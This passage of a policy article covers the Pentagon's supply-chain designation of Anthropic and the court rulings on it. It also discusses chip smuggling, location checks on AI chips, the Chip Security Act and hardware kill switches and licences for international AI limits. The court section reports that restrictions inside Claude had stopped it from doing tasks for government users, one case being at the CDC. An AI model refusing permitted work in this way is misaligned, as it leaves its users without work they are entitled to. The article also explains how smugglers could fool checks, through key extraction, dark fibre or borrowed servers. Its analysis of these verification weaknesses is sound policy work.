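That argument is more serious than the one it replaced. Tests on a new model can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, just as tests on a chip can miss a circuit that responds only to a well-chosen trigger. But the argument applies to every developer of large AI models, so the government also had to explain why it distrusted Anthropic in particular. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a real prospect of "new red lines" and described an increasingly hostile attitude in the negotiations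 (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

### Two courts and two definitions

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled against the government in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The first of the two laws at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that this definition concerns covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that many suppliers of defence software could slip unwanted functions into an update if they wanted to, but that Anthropic differed because it had asked questions and criticised the government in public. She therefore also found that designating the company a supply-chain risk was illegal retaliation for its speech.

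She doubted that the government believed its own warning. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief supporting the government. He objected that the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its product (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

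The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It was reviewing the designation under the second law, from 2018, whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao decided that this definition requires no bad motive. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, they took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

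The majority didn't find that Anthropic had a kill switch. It said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges also noted that restrictions inside Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin had given little weight to one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

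Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside words such as "sabotage", should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings don't formally conflict, because they apply different laws, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the first law. The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon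 Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

If the majority's definition survives, it could cover a chip vendor. Nvidia writes the firmware that controls how its GPUs behave and could change that behaviour in the next version for legitimate reasons. But the majority did not hold that the ability to alter a product is enough by itself. It also relied on restrictions that had already blocked some government work, and on a dispute that had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. A chip with a built-in limit on where or how it may run would fit this description much more closely than today's GPUs do.

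China's regulator had made a similar argument about Nvidia's H20 a year earlier, also without showing that a switch existed. Nvidia is a foreign company to China, whereas the Pentagon applied the argument to an American supplier whose staff had passed its own security vetting.

### Fast repairs and shared failures

The Pentagon could avoid a poisoned update by keeping the version of Claude it had already tested, but would then be using an increasingly outdated model. Similarly, the owner of an AI server can either refuse new firmware and leave known security holes open, or install it and trust that nobody has tampered with it.

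Refusing an update is often worse than accepting it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry malware used that flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, mostly machines whose owners had not installed the patch. Publishing a patch can also increase the risk for those who delay installing it, because attackers can study it to find the flaw.

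But a shared update channel also makes machines fail together. Suppose an operator's staff set up each of its 10,000 servers by hand and disable 1% of them by mistake. About 100 servers stop, and the others can take over their work. Now suppose the operator sends one automatic update to all of them, and 1% of updates are faulty. The average loss is still 100 servers per update, but 99 updates in 100 do no harm and the other one stops all 10,000 servers at once, leaving none to take over.

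The usual remedy is to update a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company had let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent detection rules to everyone at once. After the crash, it promised to release the rules in stages and give customers more control over when they arrived.

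A trial of this kind wouldn't have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, which did nothing visible for up to two weeks and then acted against only a few victims. An operator would have had to watch its test machines for months, leaving its other servers without the security fixes in the same update.

Chipmakers can also require the owner's signature on firmware in addition to the vendor's. Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, supports this. A thief with the vendor's key then couldn't install firmware without the owner's key, and the owner could decide when to install each update. In most cases, though, the owner still couldn't read the code it was approving.

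## Can the location of exported chips be checked from afar?

Locating a chip takes much less access than altering it. A regulator needs a reply that only that chip could have sent and a clock to time that reply. This check can show that a chip is still in a permitted region, but it can't find a chip whose owner has disconnected it, which a smuggler would have strong reason to do.

### How many chips reach China illegally?

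The usual estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS simulated two kinds of smuggling: shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and front companies that set up real cloud businesses and pass on part of what they buy. It ran the simulation many times with different guesses about the number of companies and the size of their orders. The median result was 140,000, and CNAS gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

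CNAS drew on reporting by six news outlets. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which together implied a stock of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. It calls those data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and measures computing power in H100 equivalents. Its middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 of these into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI got about 530,000 by adding up alleged diversions outside China and adjusting for undiscovered ones, and about 700,000 by estimating how much dealers inside China were selling. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. If the share is 10%, the known cases imply eight times as much smuggling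 as if it is 80%.

Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for about nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly state only that $510 million worth arrived there. The other case involves the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, but nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China.

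In smaller cases, Singapore charged three people with fraud over server deals worth $390 million, and a plea deal in the American case against a company called Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and middlemen in Southeast Asia.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters in Taiwan in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He blamed "our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in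 bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, which the Justice Department is also investigating. Servers often stay in their boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. When Nvidia tried to check Megaspeed's shipments, it got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to look at every box. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, but Nvidia no longer had the chips by that time.

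### How a timed reply limits the distance

A remote check can be done without the customer admitting an inspector. It needs only a network connection and the private key that recent Nvidia GPUs already use to sign reports about themselves (remote attestation). In the most widely discussed version, a trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, "pings" the chip.

1. **Challenge.** The landmark sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and starts a clock.
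2. **Signature.** The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the result back.
3. **Check.** The landmark stops the clock and uses the chip's public key to confirm that the signature is genuine.
4. **Distance.** The landmark calculates how far away the chip could be.

The signal has to travel out and back, and it can't go faster than light. If the reply takes time t and the speed of light is c, about 300,000 kilometres a second, the distance d must satisfy

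d ≤ ct ÷ 2.

For a reply after 2 milliseconds, or 0.002 seconds, the limit is

300,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 300 km.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and every router adds a delay. Each millisecond the chip spends on the signature also adds 150 kilometres to the limit.

This imprecision often doesn't matter for export controls, because the regulator only has to rule out China. Suppose a data centre is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip there could not reply in less than

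2 × 2,000 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 0.013 seconds, or 13 milliseconds.

A faster reply rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland, and a chip that really is in Johor could reply that fast even over a poor connection. Checking is harder in Hanoi, which is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A reply there would have to arrive within 0.9 milliseconds, and a chip across the city from the landmark might be too slow. A regulator would therefore need a landmark in or very near the data centre.

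### Can an operator fake the distance?

An operator can delay a chip's reply, but this makes the chip look farther away. To make it look nearer than it is, the operator would have to send the signal faster than light. Delay therefore doesn't help a smuggler who wants a chip in Shenzhen to appear to be in Johor.

The guarantee holds only if the verifier uses the speed of light to calculate distance. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that brought the method into the debate over chip exports, also considers the harder task of locating a chip without knowing where to look. Systems for this usually estimate distances from normal internet speeds. IAPS warns that an operator could deceive them by leasing dark fibre, which is unused cable, as a fast private line.

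For example, a system might assume that signals cover 100,000 kilometres a second once detours and congestion are included. If a chip replied after 20 milliseconds, the system would place it about 1,000 kilometres away. But if the signal travelled over a direct private line at 200,000 kilometres a second, the chip could be 2,000 kilometres away. The strict formula would show only that the chip was within 3,000 kilometres, which is less informative but correct.

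IAPS preferred timed replies because the alternatives are easier to fake. GPS is far more precise, but an attacker can imitate its signals with about $200 of equipment. The signals are also too weak to get through data centre walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3–100 metres | Easy to fake; poor reception indoors |
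| Nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi routers | 50–500 metres | Insecure signals; the chip would need an antenna |
| Timed replies | 10–1,000 kilometres | Needs secret keys and well-placed landmarks |
| Visit by an inspector | Exact | Shows where the chips were only on that day |

The weakest point of a timed reply is the chip's private key. A smuggler who moved a GPU to China would have physical possession of it and plenty of time to try to extract the key. If the smuggler succeeded and copied the key to an ordinary computer in Johor, that computer could answer every challenge in a couple of milliseconds, and the landmark would record the GPU as still in Malaysia. But each GPU has its own key, so hiding a thousand GPUs would mean extracting a thousand keys, unless the smuggler found a flaw that let software read them all.

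Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose to identify GPUs by their hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. In small-scale tests, their method identified previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. A working system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips, and do it quickly, because any time spent on the measurement loosens the limit on how far away the chip could be.

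### What does silence prove?

A slow reply is unlikely to reveal a smuggled chip, because the chip's new owner can block the challenge. In practice, the method confirms which chips are where they should be and leaves a list of chips that haven't answered.

Silence proves nothing about where a chip is. It may be broken, switched off, still in its box or in a data centre with no outside connection. But silence can still be useful evidence. Suppose an exporter has sold 10,000 chips, smugglers have taken 2% of them to China, and 5% of the honest owners' chips fail to answer in a given month. Then 200 smuggled chips and 490 honest ones are silent, and the chance that any one of them is in China is

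200 ÷ (200 + 490) ≈ 29%.

With these invented numbers, a missing reply raises the estimated chance that a chip was smuggled from 2% to 29%. That would justify a call or a visit, but not a penalty. The pattern of missing replies also helps distinguish smuggling from breakage, because broken chips turn up a few at a time at many companies, while the chips in a smuggled shipment might all stop replying at once or never reply.

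An owner whose chips do not respond might claim that they had failed and been scrapped. A regulator could require owners to keep broken chips or send them in, but this would make the scheme more expensive for honest companies.

A chip in transit has no power, so it can't be pinged. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in server shipments they considered likely to be diverted. These trackers can follow a box, but smugglers who find them can throw them away.

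### Who should run the checks, and what would they cost?

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious in its September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, which calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

Sending people to look for chips that don't respond could easily cost more than the software, but the sums are still small compared with the trade being policed. BIS had a total budget of $191 million in mid-2025, according to CNAS. A system that cost ten times the IAPS estimate, all in one year, would take about 5% of that. CNAS describes one smuggled order worth $120 million.

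CSET judged the possible methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concluded that pings and physical inspections are the most feasible. Pings are more robust than other ways of locating a chip remotely, and than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail chips in. They are also cheaper than physical inspections, and the difference grows as companies install more chips, because a landmark can challenge thousands of chips but an inspector has to travel to every site. CSET therefore recommends using pings for routine checks and sending inspectors to investigate leads.

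The report expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but does not promise that they would stop it. It also says the checks have serious shortcomings that the debate has paid too little attention to.

CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. If a chipmaker such as Nvidia ran them, it would have to report its own customers, some of whom spend billions of dollars. Foreign customers might worry about what else BIS was collecting if it ran the servers itself. A third party would not completely remove either problem, because it would still rely on Nvidia's certificates to recognise genuine chips, and customers would know that it answered to the American government.

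CSET also wants one organisation to know where every chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and to report any that are elsewhere. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a third party. At first, CSET would let companies choose their own methods. After a trial period, BIS could make the best methods compulsory or continue to let companies choose.

Nvidia's representatives reportedly told Congressman Bill Foster that they could track chips, which is hard to reconcile with the industry's main objection that the technology isn't ready. Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that developers have also demonstrated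 timed replies on H100s. The basic functions therefore exist, but a demonstration on a few chips doesn't show that the method would work against determined smugglers.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the better objection that location means little without context. A GPU can stay in Singapore and pass every location check while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. A ping can't detect the rental. The American rule on remote access tries to deal with such rentals separately.

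### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own monitoring tool in December 2025, describing it as an optional, read-only way for operators to spot faults and save energy. Reuters reported at the time that the tool could also estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based services can.

Customers see their GPUs on a dashboard, grouped by the site where the customer enrolled them. Once a day, or on request, the software collects a signed report from each GPU and has Nvidia's attestation service check it, so a customer can't pass off an invented serial number as a real chip.

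Nvidia supports those signed reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The tool can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but not attest it. This is a large gap, because Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hoppers. By 2025, smuggled chips were split roughly evenly between Hoppers and Blackwells. Since Hopper GPUs can produce signed reports, Nvidia could probably close much of the gap with new software.

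On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate appearance, NVIDIA announced that the tool would become compulsory for foreign GPU-rental companies (neoclouds). At that point the tool covered about 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported.

The requirement should make it harder to repeat what Megaspeed is suspected of doing. If a neocloud has bought 136,000 GPUs and only 86,000 report, Nvidia can see the difference without inspecting the hardware in person. But the customer runs the software and could remove it, and the threat of losing future supplies wouldn't deter a front company set up for one purchase.

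Unlike in CSET's proposal, Nvidia operates Fleet Intelligence and the customer manages the data, so the two companies that a bad finding would hurt most see it first. Fleet Intelligence also raises more privacy concerns than a ping, which shows that a chip is running and roughly how far away it is. IAPS describes pinging as a way for owners to prove a claim about their chips without invasive monitoring. Fleet Intelligence collects each GPU's power use, temperature, workload and errors. Although the software doesn't read the customer's models or data, a foreign cloud company might reasonably worry that these measurements show an American supplier how busy its data centres are and when a large training run begins.

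### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia's requirement is a company policy that Nvidia could drop. The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal condition of exporting advanced AI chips from any manufacturer. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 8 May 2025, a week before the House version.

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required every covered chip to have a location verification mechanism before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Licence holders would have had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had a different user or showed signs of tampering. The Commerce Department would also have had to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and then require any further mechanisms it judged appropriate.

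That last provision alarmed the industry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that it could lead to a function for slowing or disabling chips, which attackers might exploit. The warning applies much less to a ping, because the chip only signs a number and doesn't have to accept any new commands. The greater danger from pings is probably the database they would create, since a list of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to spies and anyone planning an attack.

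The House sponsors responded by adding an exclusion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a draft from August 2025, says that nothing in it should be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The draft also says it doesn't require location hardware on the chip. Companies could comply in several ways:

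- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- certification by a company with its headquarters in the United States, if it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips;
- pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- another method that the Commerce Department finds reliable.

Supporters of the bill overstate the exclusion. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes states only that the bill doesn't require them. That clause wouldn't support a future commerce secretary who wanted such a function, but it wouldn't prohibit one either.

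Audits are one way to check isolated data centres, which can't answer pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones. An operator who knows the date could borrow servers to fill empty racks, or remove chips that shouldn't be there. Inspectors could catch borrowed servers by comparing serial numbers with sales records, but only if someone keeps those records, and the bill makes a central register optional.

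The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require the mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original. The study of stronger measures would take up to two years, and the department could require those measures in the two years after that.

The March text orders a rule requiring companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. A missing reply would then be a reason to report the chip, but not proof of smuggling. A later text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), dated 28 June, says only that the rule "may include" this requirement, so the Commerce Department could leave it out. Smugglers would benefit most from that change, because their chips are the ones that would not reply.

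Another objection to location checks is that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips. China's accusation against the H20 shows that the concern is real, although Beijing also had commercial reasons to make that accusation. Customers in Malaysia or the Gulf have fewer alternatives, and the checks could even help them if Washington relaxed its licensing rules in return. The August 2025 draft would have the Commerce Department recommend where Washington could relax those rules. It would also have the department assess how well foreign chips compete with American ones. That assessment might reveal a loss of customers, but only after the loss had begun.

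The bill has unusually broad support. The committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and the other chip measures on the day Huang testified, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. The negotiated defence bill, still awaiting votes in early December, includes new requirements for companies to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

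If the final law keeps the one-year deadline and the President signs it in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the first checks. They would apply to chips that companies export or transfer abroad after that. Nobody would have to add them to chips that smugglers had already taken to China, and the new owners would be unlikely to do so voluntarily.

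## Could chips enforce limits that rival states accept?

A location check shows where a chip is but not what its owner does with it. If rival states agreed to limit AI, each would want to know that the other was keeping to the limit, and might want a way to stop it from cheating. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Five would restrict networking between chips, four include kill switches and three use licences that expire.

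Rivals could plausibly accept chips that report on their own use. Chips that need permission to keep running are much harder to accept, because whoever grants it gains power over every data centre that uses them. Sharing that power among several states changes who can abuse it but doesn't remove it.

### Reports on use

The least intrusive design is a chip that keeps a signed record of its work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls these records receipts. A receipt might state how many operations a chip contributed to a model. Adding up the receipts from thousands of chips could prove that the model took fewer operations than an agreed limit, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model.

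An operator could also use receipts to show that its chips had no time left for a secret project. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 Nvidia H100s. In a 30-day month they supply 7.2 million chip-hours, and the receipts account for 6.9 million. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the other 300,000 chip-hours could hide

300,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ operations.

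*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. One month's gap would be too small for a banned run, but the gaps from three such months would together be enough for one.

Parts of this system already exist. The H100 counts its operations, memory accesses and data traffic, but Nvidia built those counters to find faults, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as weak against an operator who wants to cheat. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. It was right 95% of the time in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. *Hardware-Level Governance* also cites an estimate that secure functions inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop,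 and another four years to deploy widely.

Reports can't prevent violations, since an operator can break the limit and stop reporting. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) likewise says that checks on exported chips can detect violations but can't enforce compliance by themselves. It suggests using export controls to try out methods that a later international agreement might need.

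### Limits on networking

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a finished model that answers questions sends out only text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example of a networking limit that uses this difference. A group of 128 chips would have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else, so it could serve a finished model but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

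A limit on how fast chips exchange data has to be very low to slow training much. For a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, one full exchange of updates is 140 gigabytes. This takes about 0.16 seconds over the H100's fastest links, which carry 900 gigabytes a second, and 140 seconds at one gigabyte a second. BIS, the US export-control agency, once asked for comments on a limit of one gigabyte a second for communication with chips outside an approved group.

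That would cripple ordinary training, but newer methods exchange updates much less often. INTELLECT-1, a model trained on computers in several countries, exchanged updates every 38 minutes, so a 140-second pause for each exchange would add only about 6% to the training time. If the link were limited to one megabyte a second, each exchange would take 39 hours, but the link could still carry roughly 250,000 words or word fragments every second.

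No AI chip has such a limit built in, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the idea as speculative. It rates limits in the data centre's network equipment as achievable without fundamental research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expects these limits to need only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would need physical access to check that nobody had added a cable.

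### Licences that expire

A chip with an expiring licence stops or slows down unless someone keeps approving its use. The licence is a short message with an expiry date, signed with the issuing authority's private key. The chip checks the signature much as it checks new firmware, then compares the date with an internal clock. The operator can bring licences into an isolated data centre on a disk, so the chip needs no internet connection. In one design, the chip runs at 1% of its normal performance after its licence expires.

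A stop command would be simpler than requiring renewals, but Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command. An owner who blocked a renewal would only shut down their own chip.

If an authority stops renewing licences that last T days, a chip licensed s days ago has T − s days left, so every chip stops within T days. If an operator has 9,000 chips on 90-day licences with evenly spread renewal dates, 100 chips stop each day after a refusal. Half have stopped after 45 days and all have stopped after 90. With seven-day licences, the operator would have one week to negotiate or find replacements. By contrast, an operator that can no longer buy new chips may still have four-fifths of its fleet after a year.

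Shorter licences let the authority respond sooner to a new danger. They also create more work for operators, and if the authority's systems failed, everyone's chips could stop before anyone fixed the fault.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that new firmware might add licences to existing AI chips. Intel has done something similar by selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. For AI chips, the designer would have to write and sign the firmware, and operators would have to install it, which they would have little reason to do voluntarily.

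A more secure version needs new chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of small licence checks across the silicon, so that disabling one achieves nothing. Each check would take about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that 40,000 is enough once each check has its own protection against physical attack. It found in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured the design. The estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four years for deployment applies here too.

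### FlexHEG

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) could combine reports, networking limits and licences in one device. A separate guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass through, and it encrypts whatever leaves. Both chips sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors activate a circuit that erases the secret keys and can destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. In Petrie and colleagues' design, this circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

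The operator's software declares each step of a training run. The guarantee processor checks the run by repeating a small sample of the calculations and comparing the results. If they match, it signs a receipt. It doesn't need to be very powerful, and Petrie and Aarne suggest a processor that can keep up with one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell GPU.

The guarantee processor could also block work that breaks a rule. For example, the rules might forbid training above a certain size unless the model passed a safety test, or allow a model to be transferred only to another approved device. An operator could also bind itself to rules for a fixed period and prove to a rival that it had done so. But the processor can't determine how people will use a result. A search for software flaws, for example, looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

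A prototype that measures a chip's power use exists, as do open designs for the security processor. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest US government rating for physical protection. But these are small encryption processors, and an enclosure for an AI chip also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate two to four years if it is easy to fit, with a research budget of $10 million to $100 million. If the chipmaker has to build it in, they estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years in total, with one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones. A chipmaker that started in December 2026 would then finish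 between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne's goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 now looks unachievable.

### Who holds the keys?

If Nvidia signed the licences for its GPUs as well as their firmware, one company subject to American law could decide whether Nvidia's chips in China kept running. China would be unlikely to accept that, and the United States would be just as unlikely to accept a Chinese company having the same power over chips in America.

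The usual answer is to divide the power. In a k-of-n scheme, n parties each hold a key and the chip accepts a message only if at least k of them have signed it. Any k holders can therefore act without the others. To block a message, enough holders must refuse that only k − 1 are left, which takes n − k + 1 of them. (Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the blocking number at n − k, which is one too few.)

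The number of holders needed to act and the number needed to block always add up to n + 1, so if acting requires one more signature, blocking requires one fewer holder. The table shows this for five holders. Its last two columns assume that each holder has an independent 5% chance of refusing to sign something harmless, and the same chance of being willing to sign something abusive.

| Scheme | Holders needed to act | Holders needed to block | Chance that refusals block a harmless message | Chance that enough holders would sign an abusive one |
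|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 23% | 0.00003% |

Real states do not decide independently. Say the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India held one key each. If three keys were enough to approve a rule, the first three holders could approve one that slowed down chips used mainly in China. If four were needed, they would also need China or India, so China would be safer. But any two holders could then block any rule, including China and India, or the United States and Japan.

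Blocking a new rule leaves the old one in place, which may be tolerable, but blocking a licence renewal shuts down the chips within T days. With 90-day licences and a 4-of-5 scheme, two governments could threaten to stop every chip in the system within three months. The higher threshold that protects China from an abusive rule would also make this kind of coercion easier.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore require more signatures for some messages than for others. All the main powers would have to sign a new set of rules, but fewer, perhaps only one, could extend existing rules that were about to expire. If there were five powers and one signature was enough for an extension, any power could veto a new restriction, but the chips would stop only if all five refused to extend the existing rules.

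This is probably the best of the published arrangements, but it has two drawbacks. One reluctant government could keep outdated limits in force for years while AI developers learned to do more with less computing power. A government could also agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Chips could report which rules they were enforcing, but the government might claim that any chips that failed to report had been lost in transit.

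A firmware update could change who holds the keys. If any three of five holders can approve an update, three of them could approve one that removes the other two. Engineers could write the list of holders permanently into the chip, but then nobody could replace a stolen key or correct a mistake.

### Could the hardware withstand a government?

An organisation that wants to break a limit may own the chips and have its own laboratories and years to work on the attack. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat even the best secure enclosures on sale, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. As with the identity keys of smuggled chips, an attack that someone has to repeat on every chip matters much less than one that software can spread.

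*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes three kinds of adversary. Companies would mostly try to get around the software, and existing protections such as signed firmware can deal with much of that. Well-funded private groups could also attack some of the hardware. Governments could take chips apart, but the more serious danger is that they might corrupt the design or the factory and so weaken a whole production run. The study concludes that chips don't have to be tamper-proof if inspectors can later see that someone has tampered with them, which is similar to the standard nuclear inspectors use.

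Tamper-evident seals are enough for reports on chip use, because the other side can see a broken seal and know not to trust the reports. They are less suitable for enforcing rules, because a state willing to cheat openly can free its chips from the limit before the other side sees evidence of tampering.

Inspectors would also have to check the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough tests on one finished device in every thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that the sample would include at least one is

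1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The inspectors would then have to recognise the alteration, and existing methods for finding malicious circuits are not reliable enough to guarantee that.

Rivals who distrust each other's designs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the chip would work only while the two processors agreed. A hidden weakness in one processor would not be enough to get around the rules. But either supplier could build in a fault that made the processors disagree and stopped the chip. This is a hardware version of a 2-of-2 key scheme and has the same drawback. With three processors and a majority vote, one faulty processor would not be enough to get around the rules or stop the chip, but the rivals would have to agree on a third supplier.

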